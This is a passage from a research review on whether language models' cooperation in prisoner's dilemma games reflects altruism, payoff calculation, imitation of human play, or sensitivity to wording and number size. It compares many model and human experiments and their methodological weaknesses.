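The last round of a repeated game presents the same choice as a single game, yet Claude and GPT-4o cooperated in the last round and defected in the single game. They apparently responded to whether the game was described as repeated, without checking whether any rounds remained. A model that has learned to cooperate in repeated games and defect in single ones would do the same without calculating anything from the payoffs.

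The bottom row comes from tests in which Pal and colleagues used the familiar payoffs and set the stopping probability to 1%, 10%, 20% and 50%. At 50%, cooperating with a GRIM partner earns only as much as defecting, and any doubt about the partner makes defection better. In data compiled by Kasberger and colleagues, people cooperated only 21% of the time in a game with nearly the same K and a 50% stopping probability.

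Gemini opened with cooperation less often as the stopping probability rose. The rate fell from 98% to either 20% or 46%, as two of the paper's tables give different figures. GPT-5 still opened with cooperation but became less likely to return to it after defecting. As the stopping probability rose from 20% to 50%, its cooperation rate fell from 100% to 64% after mutual defection, and from 78% to 18% after it had exploited its partner.

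Claude's answers were the same at every stopping probability. Llama played GRIM or something very close to it throughout, although it had been forgiving when the prompt mentioned only "several rounds". Llama seems to have reacted to the sentence about stopping and not to the number in it. GPT-4 reacted even more strongly. According to Pal and colleagues, Akata and colleagues found that it defected in every round once the prompt gave a stopping probability, however small.

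GPT-5 and Gemini therefore fit the view best, though neither fits it completely. Both reason before they answer, and GPT-5 ran at its high reasoning setting. GPT-4o and Llama answer directly, and Pal and colleagues list no reasoning setting for Claude. One would expect this pattern if models need to reason before answering to work out when to cooperate, but five models are too few to rule out coincidence.

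### Telling the models to maximise their points

If a model already maximises its points, telling it to do so should not change its behaviour. Pal and colleagues tested the effect of adding this instruction to the prompt, as well as eight other sentences, using the familiar payoffs and "several rounds".

Once instructed to maximise its own points, Claude always defected. Gemini and GPT-4o also never opened with cooperation, and after mutual cooperation they cooperated in only 24% and 30% of replies, respectively. GPT-5 and Llama still opened with cooperation and kept cooperating with a cooperative partner, although both became less forgiving.

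The instruction made the models' strategies earn less. In simulated games among all five, with a 1% stopping probability, Claude's average fell from 3.0 points a round to 1.4. Llama, which now played GRIM, did best with 1.8.

If a game lasts five rounds on average, GRIM earns more than constant defection as long as the chance of meeting another GRIM player is above 14%, although constant defection is the best reply to a partner that always defects. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o seem to have treated the instruction as a request to be selfish in each round, without working out which strategy would earn the most. Defection under such an instruction is therefore also weak evidence of calculation.

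Other sentences had similarly large effects. All five models almost always defected when asked to exploit the other agent as much as possible. When asked to think about winning, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o almost always defected, while GPT-5 and Llama played strategies close to GRIM. When Pal and colleagues told the models to "be a saint", all of them cooperated unconditionally except Llama, which played Forgiver.

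Even the vague instruction to play like a pro changed two models' strategies. After exploiting its partner, Claude returned to cooperation 10% of the time instead of 100%, and Llama switched to GRIM. The payoffs and the length of the game were the same in all these prompts, so a player that already maximised its points would have had no reason to change.

### Cooperating because the partner is similar

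A self-interested model may also cooperate in a single round if it predicts that its partner will probably make the same choice. If the partner makes the same choice with probability p, cooperating earns pR + (1 − p)S on average and defecting earns pP + (1 − p)T, so cooperating earns more when p is above 1/(1 + K). *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, from August 2026, gave nine models a similarity score and told them to maximise their own points. The payoffs were T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, so K was 1/3 and the predicted switch to cooperation was at a score of 75%. Each model gave ten replies at each score, and six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%.

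A different calculation fits the results better, though. In their written reasoning, the models most often assumed that a partner who did not choose as they did would defect. Under that assumption, defecting always earns P, so the switch should come at (P − S)/(R − S), or 50% in the original game. When the experimenters raised the payoff for mutual cooperation to 5 and then to about 10, this rule predicted switches at 20% and 10%, while 1/(1 + K) still predicted about 60% and 55%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma reached nearly full cooperation at scores of 10% to 30%, much closer to the 20% and 10% predictions. Gemini's switch in the original game became sharper with more reasoning, as we would expect if it was doing a calculation. GPT-5.4 mini, which never cooperated, treated its partner's choice as independent of its own. Gemini cooperated even when the score came from comparing random die rolls,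 which carry no information about what the partner will do, so a correct formula did not guarantee a sensible choice.

### Beliefs and choices in reasoning traces

A model's choices alone do not show whether it calculated anything. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das and Dube, 2026) looks for evidence in the text that a model writes before it answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small open model, played 250 games of 30 rounds each against opponents that followed one of five fixed strategies: constant cooperation, constant defection, random choice, tit-for-tat or GRIM. The prompt included up to ten previous rounds and a statement that the game would probably continue, but not the name of the opponent's strategy.

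Das and Dube stopped the model's reasoning after each sentence and measured which move it would make and which opponent it guessed it was facing. They also removed sentences one at a time to see which ones affected the later text. The model typically reviewed the history, formed and checked a guess about the opponent, and calculated the expected payoffs.

The model's belief about its opponent usually settled before its choice did. At the median, the belief settled 29% of the way through the text against a constant defector and 40% of the way through against a constant cooperator. The choice settled only at 98%. In one game against a constant cooperator, the model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23, as a self-interested player should against an opponent who never retaliates.

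The same process led the model to make mistakes against tit-for-tat that lowered its payoff. In almost half of the rounds against tit-for-tat, the model's final identification of its opponent was wrong, and in 94.6% of these cases it had identified the opponent correctly earlier in the text. After several rounds of mutual defection, it increasingly misidentified tit-for-tat as constant defection and kept defecting, although returning to cooperation would have earned more.

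Das and Dube studied one small model and did not vary the payoffs, so their results do not give a threshold. But the results show how two models that calculate in the same way could stop cooperating at different payoffs. If one correctly identifies a tit-for-tat partner and the other misclassifies it as a constant defector, the second will defect even at payoffs where cooperation would earn it more.

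## Third view: models reproduce how people respond to payoffs

A language model learns by predicting text that people wrote. If that text reflects how people behave when cooperating earns them less, a model may cooperate about as often as people do at the same payoffs. It could do this without valuing the partner's payoff or working out which choice earns more. On this view, a model's cooperation threshold comes from people, and any gap between its threshold and theirs is due to imperfect imitation.

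A model that imitates people should cooperate as often as they do in each game, even where human choices fit neither altruism nor self-interest. Testing this requires human cooperation rates for many combinations of payoffs, which one large experiment provides.

### Five types of player in 121 games

In *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games* (Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues, 2016), 541 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona each played 13 to 18 one-shot games. Each game had a new anonymous partner and new payoffs, and players saw the result afterwards. The two options were shown as randomly chosen colours. Players earned points that gave them tickets in a lottery for shopping vouchers.

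R was always 10 and P was always 5. S took every whole number from 0 to 10 and T every whole number from 5 to 15, which gives 121 games. Only 25 of them are prisoner's dilemmas, and all 25 meet the condition 2R > T + S. The other games fall into three regions or on the borders between regions:

| Region | Payoffs | Best choice for a selfish player | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > 10, S < 5 | Defect | 29% |
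| Stag hunt | T < 10, S < 5 | Do what the partner does | 46% |
| Snowdrift | T > 10, S > 5 | Do the opposite of the partner | 40% |
| Harmony | T < 10, S > 5 | Cooperate | 80% |

Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues then described each person by four numbers, their cooperation rates in the four regions, and had an algorithm group people with similar numbers. Five groups fitted best:

| Type | Share of people | Cooperates when | In a prisoner's dilemma |
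|---|---|---|---|
| Envious | 30% | S ≥ T | Defects |
| Pessimist | 21% | S > P | Defects |
| Optimist | 20% | R > T | Defects |
| Trustful | 17% | Always | Cooperates |
| Undefined | 12% | At random, about half the time | Cooperates half the time |

Optimists choose the option with the highest possible payoff, and pessimists choose the one with the better worst case. Envious players avoid ending up with less than their partner, even when they earn fewer points by doing so. These names are interpretations, and Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues note that a lack of trust could also explain the envious group. The grouping is robust, because five groups still fitted best after the researchers randomly removed up to 55% of the participants.

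### What the types imply for a payoff sweep

If everyone followed these rules exactly, cooperation would change in steps at the borders between regions. In a temptation sweep with S fixed at 2, the optimists, the trustful and half of the undefined players would cooperate while T is below R (10), giving a cooperation rate of 43%. Once T passed R, the optimists would start defecting and the rate would fall to 23%, where it would stay however high T went.

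The optimists therefore switch at the edge of the prisoner's dilemma, and no type switches inside it. Lowering S within the prisoner's dilemma should change nothing either, because the pessimists have already switched at S = P. A model that imitated this crowd perfectly would mostly defect in all 25 games, so a sweep through them would not show where its cooperation rate crosses 50%.

The rules are a simplification. People cooperated in 29% of their choices in the prisoner's dilemmas, not 23%. Gächter and colleagues also found that when people saw several games, cooperation fell as T rose within the prisoner's dilemma. The Barcelona data are too few to show how flat the response is within that game. People made about 69 choices in each game, so a rate near 29% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, and the average person played only about three prisoner's dilemmas.

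However, cooperation appears to change smoothly when averaged over the whole grid. Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues found that the rates fall close to a single curve when plotted against S − T. In the prisoner's dilemmas, this is also a curve in K, because R − P is always 5 and K therefore equals 5/(T − S). But simulated players who followed the five rules reproduced the same pattern, so a group can appear to respond to K even if nobody in it does. Games with equal S − T lie in different regions, and optimists and pessimists are about equally common, so a 20-point drop at T = R and a 21-point drop at S = P blend into a gradual slope.

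### Three small models on the same grid

In *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the 121 games. All three are small open models that newer ones have since replaced. Each model played each game 20 times, in separate prompts, and was not told to play a particular kind of person.

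They compared the resulting rates with the human ones and with the Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can earn more by changing their own choice. To get one equilibrium rate per game, they simulated a population that starts out half cooperative and in which the choice that earns more spreads. The gaps in the table are square roots of the mean squared differences that they report:

| | Average cooperation | Gap from people | Correlation with people | Gap from equilibrium | Correlation with equilibrium |
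|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.0% | | | 31 points | 0.78 |
| Llama | 40.2% | 18 points | 0.89 | 30 points | 0.77 |
| Mistral | 72.2% | 30 points | 0.70 | 43 points | 0.60 |
| Qwen | 56.8% | 25 points | 0.79 | 19 points | 0.93 |
| Equilibrium | 50.0% | 31 points | 0.78 | | |

Llama behaved most like people, and its play was closer to theirs than the equilibrium was. With only 20 plays per game, chance could account for up to half of the mean squared difference between Llama and people. Qwen came closest to the equilibrium, and Mistral resembled neither people nor the equilibrium.

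The models also responded differently to each payoff:

- **Llama** cooperated most when S was at least as high as T, which is the envious players' rule. Along a row of rising T its cooperation fell, and it was clearly lower once T exceeded R, where the optimists switch. Up a column of rising S its cooperation increased. The changes were more abrupt than in the equilibrium.
- **Mistral** behaved much like an optimist. Its cooperation dropped where T passes R, and S mattered little. Even so, its average of 72.2% is possible only if it cooperated in at least 39% of the games with T above 10, where people cooperated about 35% of the time.
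- **Qwen** stayed close to the equilibrium. When S is below 5, the equilibrium calls for cooperation until T reaches S + 5, so along the row S = 2 it switches to defection at T = 7. When S is above 5, full cooperation lasts until T = 10 and then declines gradually. Up the column T = 12, the equilibrium rate is zero until S passes 5, then 33% at S = 6 and 60% at S = 8.

None of these figures is for the prisoner's dilemma alone. Cera Palatsi and colleagues show the models' rates for single games only as colours on a map and give no average for the 25 prisoner's dilemmas, so we can't compare Llama's rate in those games with the human rate of 29%. The fit over the whole grid is a poor substitute because much of it comes from differences between regions of the grid. Even the equilibrium, under which nobody cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma, has a correlation of 0.78 with people's behaviour. If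 Llama had matched people perfectly in the other 96 games, its overall error would still allow a gap of 39 points in the prisoner's dilemmas.

### How much of the match comes from the method

Cera Palatsi and colleagues first gave the models the instructions that people had read in Barcelona. The answers were chatty and took little account of the payoffs, so the researchers kept revising the prompt and reading the new answers until they looked plausible. They cut the background, stressed that there was only one round, changed "opponent" to "other player" and replaced the lottery tickets with 10 euros per point.

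The models often defected in harmony games to beat the other player, much as the envious 30% of people did. The experimenters treated this as a misunderstanding and removed it with one of the changes, which added sentences explaining that the difference in points does not affect the prize. The participants in Barcelona had received no such explanation.

The way of collecting answers mattered as much as the wording. Four methods gave four different maps for Llama:

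| Method | Llama's cooperation |
|---|---|
| Ask for one letter | Almost random |
| Ask for a long answer, then have Qwen pick out the choice | Higher in harmony games |
| Also tell the model to compare the outcomes step by step | Higher where S ≥ T, lower where T > R |
| Also have Qwen reject answers with faulty reasoning | Closest to people |

The maps differ because of changes in how Llama answered and which answers counted, not because Qwen misread the answers. Qwen identified the choice correctly in 97 of 100 long answers that the experimenters had labelled by hand.

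Cera Palatsi and colleagues tried several versions of the step-by-step prompt and of the instructions for rejecting answers. They kept the versions that produced the most cooperation where S ≥ T, because they reasoned that cooperating is the only sensible choice in those games. But high cooperation in those games is also the most striking feature of the human map, so Llama's agreement with people there is partly a result of this selection.

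No prisoner's dilemma has S ≥ T, so the selection did not directly tune the models' behaviour in those games, but the filter may have. Its instructions to Qwen included six worked examples, only one of which was a prisoner's dilemma, with T = 15 and S = 1. That example showed a good answer that chose defection but none that chose cooperation. If Qwen generalised from it, the filter would have rejected some cooperative answers and lowered the cooperation rate. The experimenters switched the filter off for a game when no answer to it passed, but this affected at most a quarter of the answers to any game.

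Llama's almost random one-letter answers are hard to explain under the simplest version of the imitation view. If Llama had absorbed from its training text how often people cooperate at given payoffs, its direct answers should show some trace of this. A supporter can reply that people explain their choices in sentences, so a model needs room to write before it can imitate them. That is possible, but the step-by-step prompt had Llama group the outcomes by its own choice and compare them, which draws attention to the best and worst payoff of each option. Optimists and pessimists look at these same payoffs, so Llama may have reached human-looking choices through simple comparisons that the prompt suggested.

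### Memorisation and games that people have not played

Llama might also have seen the original experiment in its training data. Cera Palatsi and colleagues reply that they also had Llama play 320 new games, with S and T ranging from 0 to 20, whose results it could not have memorised because nobody had run them with people. They add that the three models were probably not retrieving the same stored results, because they behaved very differently despite learning from similar collections of internet text.

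There are no human results for the new games, so they cannot yet support the claim that Llama predicts people. A model that had learned the rule "cooperate when S ≥ T" from descriptions of the experiment could also apply it to new payoffs. The differences between the models count against both the imitation view and memorisation. If models learned the human threshold from human text, those trained on similar text should have similar thresholds.

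Cera Palatsi and colleagues suggest that training and alignment lead only some models to imitate people, and that Qwen may have been trained on more game theory or may reason better. Human writing contains textbook advice to defect as well as records of people cooperating. A model that imitates textbooks and one that imitates players would stop cooperating at different payoffs, so knowing that a model was trained on human text is not enough to predict where it will stop.

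The experimenters preregistered a human experiment on the new games, publishing the procedure before anyone collects data. Twenty-five of these games have the payoff order of a prisoner's dilemma, with T from 16 to 20, and 10 of those also satisfy 2R > T + S. The equilibrium predicts no cooperation in any of the 25. In Llama's map, cooperation falls unevenly as T rises. The map also predicts high cooperation wherever S ≥ T, regardless of R and P, which would be a distinctive success if people did the same.

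### Six models and Dal Bó's repeated games

*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) is the benchmark for repeated games. Students played prisoner's dilemmas that either ended at random or lasted a known number of rounds, with matching expected lengths. They cooperated 9% of the time in the one-shot games and 38% of the time when the continuation probability δ was 3/4.

Dal Bó used two sets of payoffs. The first had T = 100, R = 65, P = 35 and S = 10, and the second raised R to 75 and P to 45. K is 1/3 in both, but GRIM can sustain cooperation from δ = 0.54 in the first set and from 0.45 in the second. At δ = 1/2, cooperation could therefore be an equilibrium only in the second set, where both players cooperated in almost 19% of outcomes, compared with less than 3% in the first. People responded to a difference in payoffs that does not change K, so a model that imitates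 them accurately would have to respond to it too.

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, gave the first set of payoffs to six models, all since superseded. The prompt closely followed the human instructions, including the roll of a four-sided die to decide whether the game went on, and told each model that it was an undergraduate at UCLA. It therefore came close to asking for imitation. The table shows cooperation rates in per cent:

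| Length of game | People | Average of models | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 10 | 16 | 22 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 38 | 25 |
| 2 rounds | 10 | 21 | 38 | 3 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 38 |
| 4 rounds | 21 | 24 | 47 | 3 | 21 | 2 | 31 | 41 |
| δ = 0 | 9 | 33 | 31 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 100 | 63 |
| δ = 0.5 | 27 | 38 | 48 | 9 | 23 | 2 | 100 | 65 |
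| δ = 0.75 | 38 | 38 | 37 | 4 | 14 | 1 | 99 | 66 |

At δ = 0.75 the models' average cooperation rate equaled the human rate, but individual models' rates ranged from 1% to 99%. GPT-4o was also close to the human rate at δ = 0.75, but at δ = 0 it cooperated more than three times as often as people did. DeepSeek-V3's rates were the most similar to people's overall, but its cooperation fell from 23% to 14% between δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.75, while human cooperation rose.

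A game with δ = 0 is a one-round game described differently, and people treated the two alike. The models, on average, cooperated twice as often when the prompt described a die. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperation rate rose from 38% to 100%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance with 32 choices in each version. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models respond more to the mention of possible future rounds than to how likely those rounds are.

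The comparison has two flaws. The human rates seem to combine both of Dal Bó's sets of payoffs, while the models played only the first, so the human rate at δ = 0.5 is probably too high for a fair comparison. The models also played against one another, and students might have behaved differently against that mix of models than against other students. Neither flaw explains why the models treated two versions of a single round differently.

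### Changing partners every round

People cooperate less when they cannot expect to meet a partner again. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* tests whether five small open models do the same, using payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 over 100 rounds. It copies a human experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues, in which people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing ones.

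No model showed a drop of that size. Gemma's cooperation rate fell from 93% to 88%, while Phi's rose from 28% to 50%. Llama 3.1 8B also cooperated more with changing partners, and for most of the game it cooperated well above the human rate. The same model's map resembled the human one in the Barcelona games, but here it had to answer with a single letter, the method that gave Cera Palatsi and colleagues almost random choices. Its likeness to people evidently does not carry over from one prompt and game to another.

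The prompt told each model that it was a human with limited ability to compute optimal strategies, which should have made it easier for a model to imitate people. However, the experiment included no significance tests, and the partner in the changing condition had no memory of earlier rounds, whereas people in the original study could remember them.

### Matching the group without matching its members

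*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people as individual players. In the human experiment, hundreds of people each played against all their neighbours in a network at once. The payoffs were T = 10, R = 7 and P = S = 0. Defecting against a defector therefore earned no more than cooperating, which makes the game only a borderline prisoner's dilemma.

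Nine open models played on a lattice with 625 positions and differed widely in how often they cooperated. Versions of two Llama models whose alignment training others had modified behaved differently from the originals, which suggests that later training can change whatever a model has picked up from human text. For the remaining tests, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues chose Llama 4, the model whose average was closest to the human one. Its match with the human group average is therefore partly a result of choosing the closest of nine models.

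Like people, the Llama 4 players cooperated less after the first rounds and then settled at a steady level. But their individual rates were usually much more alike:

| Network | People, average | Llama 4, average | People, standard deviation | Llama 4, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 37% | 29% | 17 points | 7 points |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 41% | 31% | 16 points | 15 points |
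| Lattice, changing neighbours | 29% | 24% | 21 points | 5 points |
| Uneven network, changing neighbours | 32% | 36% | 21 points | 9 points |

In the uneven network with fixed neighbours, where players had 2 to 16 neighbours, the standard deviations are nearly equal. Even there, simulated players who all cooperated at random at the average human rate matched the distribution of human rates better than Llama 4 did. Varying the temperature or giving the players different backgrounds made little difference. Qwen 3 32B also varied less than people.

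The models also differed from people in how they responded to others. People's cooperation rose roughly linearly with the number of neighbours who had just cooperated. Llama 4's response was often steeper and less regular. On the lattice with fixed neighbours, its chance of cooperating again after cooperating differed from the human one by about 40 percentage points. After defecting, it was less likely to cooperate when more of its neighbours had cooperated, whereas people were more likely to. Replacing a fifth of the players with random ones reduced the 40-point difference to about 26 points.

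GPT-3 showed the same lack of variety in earlier work. According to Cera Palatsi and colleagues, the most advanced version gave the same answer each time it faced the same choice about dividing money. To reproduce the range of human answers, the experimenter had to tell 52% of the simulated people to be selfish, 32% to maximise the total and 15% to dislike inequality.

Cera Palatsi and colleagues tried to match only group averages. Each of their plays was a separate prompt, so their data contain no individual players to sort into types. This matters for a payoff sweep because the shape of a group's cooperation curve depends on where its members switch from cooperating to defecting. If a model's simulated players all switch near the same payoff, its cooperation rate may cross 50% at the same point as the human rate but fall far more steeply. The model would then cooperate more often than people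 just below that point and less often just above it.

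## Fourth view: the threshold depends on wording and number size more than on incentives

On the first three views, a model stops cooperating because of the payoffs, whether it values its partner's points, calculates its own or imitates people. On the fourth, many models may hardly respond to incentives. Such a model could cooperate out of habit in every game of a sweep, or react to things that shouldn't matter, such as the size of the numbers, the language of the prompt or the order of the questions. We could then learn little from the payoff at which it stops cooperating.

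### GPT-3.5 in twelve repeated games

GPT-3.5, an old model, shows the clearest flat response to incentives. In 2023, Kasberger and colleagues had it play twelve games for which they had compiled human cooperation rates, with T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12. In each game, 250 pairs of GPT-3.5 players played ten rounds without knowing when the game would end. The prompt told them to maximise their total payoff and plan carefully, and it repeated the continuation probability δ in every round. The players had to answer questions about the game correctly before choosing.

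The table shows GPT-3.5's cooperation rates, with the human rates from the same version of the paper in brackets:

| R | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.75 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 76% (8%) | 76% (19%) | 79% (36%) | 75% (57%) |
| 40 | 81% (21%) | 80% (60%) | 81% (80%) | 81% (83%) |
| 48 | 75% (45%) | 78% (68%) | 82% (89%) | 81% (88%) |

Raising R from 32 to 48 increased human cooperation by more than 40 points and GPT-3.5's by less than 3, averaged over the four values of δ. Raising δ from 0.5 to 0.95 added 51 points for people and about 1 for the model. At R = 40 and δ = 0.9, the model and people cooperated at almost the same rate, so an experiment that tested only that combination would have missed the difference.

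Calculating payoffs cannot explain these rates. Players told to maximise their payoff cooperated in three quarters of their choices at R = 32 and δ = 0.5, where even the GRIM strategy cannot sustain cooperation.

Altruism does not fit the results well either. At R = 32, a player needs an α of at least 0.9 to cooperate with a partner it expects to cooperate. Such a player would also cooperate with defectors, which takes an α of only 0.52. But Kasberger and colleagues estimate that only 8% to 20% of the GPT-3.5 players cooperated unconditionally. Most of the players used strategies that punish defection, such as tit-for-tat, GRIM and win-stay-lose-shift.

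Strong guilt is harder to rule out, because a player with β = 0.5 would cooperate with cooperators at all three rewards and defect against defectors. A flat curve may therefore mean either that a model ignores the payoffs or that its threshold lies outside the range tested.

Akata and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 never cooperated again after its partner had defected once, although giving it more information about the partner could change its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4, a later model, kept the same strategy as the number of points it gave up by cooperating rose from 1 to 9.

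### Multiplying every payoff by the same number

A more direct test is to multiply all four payoffs by the same factor, which changes the numbers but not the incentives. K, greed and fear stay the same, and the factor cancels in both thresholds for δ and in the conditions for altruism and guilt. A model that chooses only by weighing payoffs, its own or its partner's, should therefore behave the same whatever the factor.

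*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* reports such a test from August and September 2026. The prompt described a criminal interrogation and gave the outcomes as penalties to minimise: 0 for betraying a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 6 for mutual defection and 10 for cooperating with a defector. These give a K of 0.4, greed of 0.2 and fear of 0.4. The researchers multiplied the penalties by ten factors ranging from 0.01 to 1,000.

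Each of five models played ten-round games against itself, 200 for each factor. The games were split equally between five languages and four combinations of personas, one-line descriptions of each player's character. The prompt announced the number of rounds, so backward induction predicts constant defection whatever the factor. The table shows cooperation rates at seven of the ten factors, and the last column gives the gap between the highest and lowest of all ten:

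| Model | ×0.01 | ×0.1 | ×0.25 | ×1 | ×2 | ×100 | ×1,000 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 38% | 37% | 45% | 44% | 41% | 40% | 8 points |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 54% | 64% | 58% | 64% | 66% | 65% | 24 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79% | 69% | 87% | 77% | 71% | 73% | 68% | 19 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 48% | 49% | 46% | 42% | 43% | 40% | 41% | 10 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 44% | 82% | 81% | 91% | 65% | 87% | 64 points |

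As the penalties grew, GPT and Grok became more cooperative, Qwen became slightly less so, and Gemini's and Claude's cooperation rose and fell. The average cooperation rate across the models varies by only 15 points because these changes partly cancel out.

GPT's and Grok's cooperation rates cross 50% between two of the smallest factors, so by the usual definition both have a cooperation threshold in the factor, which has nothing to do with incentives. In the human repeated games, K would have to change by about 0.5 to 0.7 to produce a change in cooperation as large as Grok's, but a temptation sweep in the familiar game changes K by only 0.33.

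The effect already appeared in the first round, before the players had any history to respond to. Grok's rate of opening with cooperation varied by 76 points across the factors, Gemini's by 37, GPT's by 31 and Claude's by 18, but Qwen's by only 5.

Most of the large changes involve decimals. Every penalty is a whole number at the seven factors from 0.5 upwards, and over those factors the range shrinks to 5 points for Claude, 10 for GPT, 12 for Gemini, 3 for Qwen and 28 for Grok. Claude's and Qwen's ranges are about what chance would produce, since each rate has a margin of error of 3 to 5 points. Grok's rate falls from 88% at ×10 to 65% at ×100, then rises to 87% at ×1,000. That drop is too large to be chance, and it doesn't fit any simple response to higher stakes.

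The study offers four possible explanations:

- The story and the persona stay the same while the numbers shrink, so they may have more influence when the numbers are small.
- Decimals are rare in texts about rewards, and a model reads them as different pieces of text from whole numbers.
- Companies train their models differently after the initial learning from text.
- Models may have picked up a distorted version of how people respond to stakes.

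One small test counts against a simple version of the second explanation. Writing the penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed Gemini's cooperation by about 1 point, while raising the factor from 0.1 to 1 changed it by almost 10 points.

These results come mainly from small, cheap models, and the version of Grok tested doesn't reason before answering. They may not hold for larger models or models that reason at length.

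### The same numbers in another language or with another persona

The effect of number size also depends on the language. As the factor rose from 0.01 to 1, GPT's cooperation rose from 45% to 86% in English but fell from 75% to 55% in French. Grok's rate in English ranged from 14% to 100%, while Qwen's varied by only 8 points in French and in Chinese.

Wording may account for some of the differences between languages. The Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told the model to maximise its reward. This mismatch doesn't affect the opposite trends in English and French, although each rate comes from only 40 games.

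The personas had a stranger effect. Each player read either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish" in the language of the prompt. The table shows how much more often players cooperated with the cooperative persona than with the selfish one, in percentage points:

| Model | Factors 0.01 and 0.1 | Factors 0.25 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
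| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |

At the two smallest factors, where no penalty is above 1, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. At larger factors, this effect reversed in Claude and Gemini and nearly vanished in GPT, but Qwen and Grok still cooperated more when told they were selfish. A sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, followed the personas at every factor, so small numbers don't confuse every model in this way.

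The study suggests that the interrogation story may have misled Qwen and Grok. A cooperative suspect might help their accomplice or the police, and helping the police means defecting. The same ambiguity could explain why Claude and Gemini reversed at small factors, if the story influenced their choices more when the penalties were tiny. Nobody has yet tested this by removing the story.

The personas also make the average rates harder to interpret. Qwen cooperated 44% of the time overall, but 7% with the cooperative persona and 80% with the selfish one. Since every player had a persona, the experiment doesn't show how much number size affects a model without one.

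### Habit or commitment?

In all five models, the model's own last move predicted its next move better than its partner's last move did, as we would expect if models cooperate out of habit. Grok was 69 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperating than after defecting, but only 19 points more likely after its partner had cooperated than after its partner had defected. The two figures were 57 and 17 for Gemini, 28 and 14 for GPT, and 29 and 24 for Claude. For Qwen, the first figure was 75, and it cooperated slightly less often after its partner had cooperated than after its partner had defected.

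This is weaker evidence of habit than it seems, because a player with an uncooperative persona will keep defecting even without a habit. If Qwen's players ignored the past and cooperated 7% or 80% of the time depending on their persona, their own last move would still appear to shift their cooperation rate by about 54 points. By the same calculation, the personas account for only about 13 of Grok's 69 points.

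Some of the rest may come from players that chose a plan at the start. About 60% of Grok's and Qwen's players made the same choice in all ten rounds, compared with 9% of Claude's. But in these data, a player that planned to cooperate throughout looks the same as one that just repeated its last move.

### Earlier models at three payoff scales

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) ran a smaller version of the experiment with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, multiplying the payoffs by 0.1, 1 and 10 in both English and Vietnamese. As in the larger experiment, the effect differed by model. GPT-4o defected more as the numbers shrank, Mistral defected more as they grew, and Claude showed no clear pattern. The OpenAI and Anthropic models behaved much like the later ones from the same companies.

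Claude's behaviour in Vietnamese suggests a simpler cause. When the factor was 0.1, Claude seemed to maximise its penalties instead of minimising them. A model that makes this mistake cooperates because cooperating gives it the worst result, so its cooperation doesn't show generosity.

Even Huynh and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the numbers are rewards or penalties. They introduce the numbers as rewards, with T = 10 and R = 6, which would make Option A the cooperative choice. But they call Option A defection and, like the 2026 study, report the totals as penalties. The results make sense only if the numbers are penalties.

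### A human experiment on stakes, repeated with models

People also respond to the size of payoffs. In an experiment by Yamagishi and colleagues (2016), 162 Japanese students played 30 one-shot games for 100, 200 or 400 yen. Each player could keep the money or give it up, in which case the other player received twice as much. If X is the amount at stake, T = 3X, R = 2X, P = X and S = 0, so K is always 1/3. The students nevertheless cooperated less when more money was at stake.

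One simple explanation for cooperation is that people get a fixed satisfaction, m, from doing the right thing. Keeping the money earns X more than giving it away, whatever the other player does, so such a person cooperates only while X is below m. A model with a fixed preference for cooperating should also cooperate most when the numbers are tiny. Qwen fits this pattern, since it cooperated slightly less as the numbers grew, but GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok cooperated more.

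Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2024), in *Homo-Silicus*, repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, all long since superseded. They simulated 400 students with each model and gave each student all three amounts in one of four orders. None of the models reproduced the human decline. GPT-3.5 and Gemini cooperated slightly more for 400 yen than for 100. GPT-4's cooperation rate hardly changed and was well below the human rate.

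The order of the games mattered more than the amounts. All three models cooperated most in the first game and least in the last, regardless of which amount came first. This order effect could have produced part of the small increase in GPT-3.5 and Gemini, because in the four orders the experimenters used, 100 yen came first or last but never second. Someone who ran the games only from low to high stakes would have seen cooperation fall, as it does in people, and might have mistaken the effect of order for a response to money.

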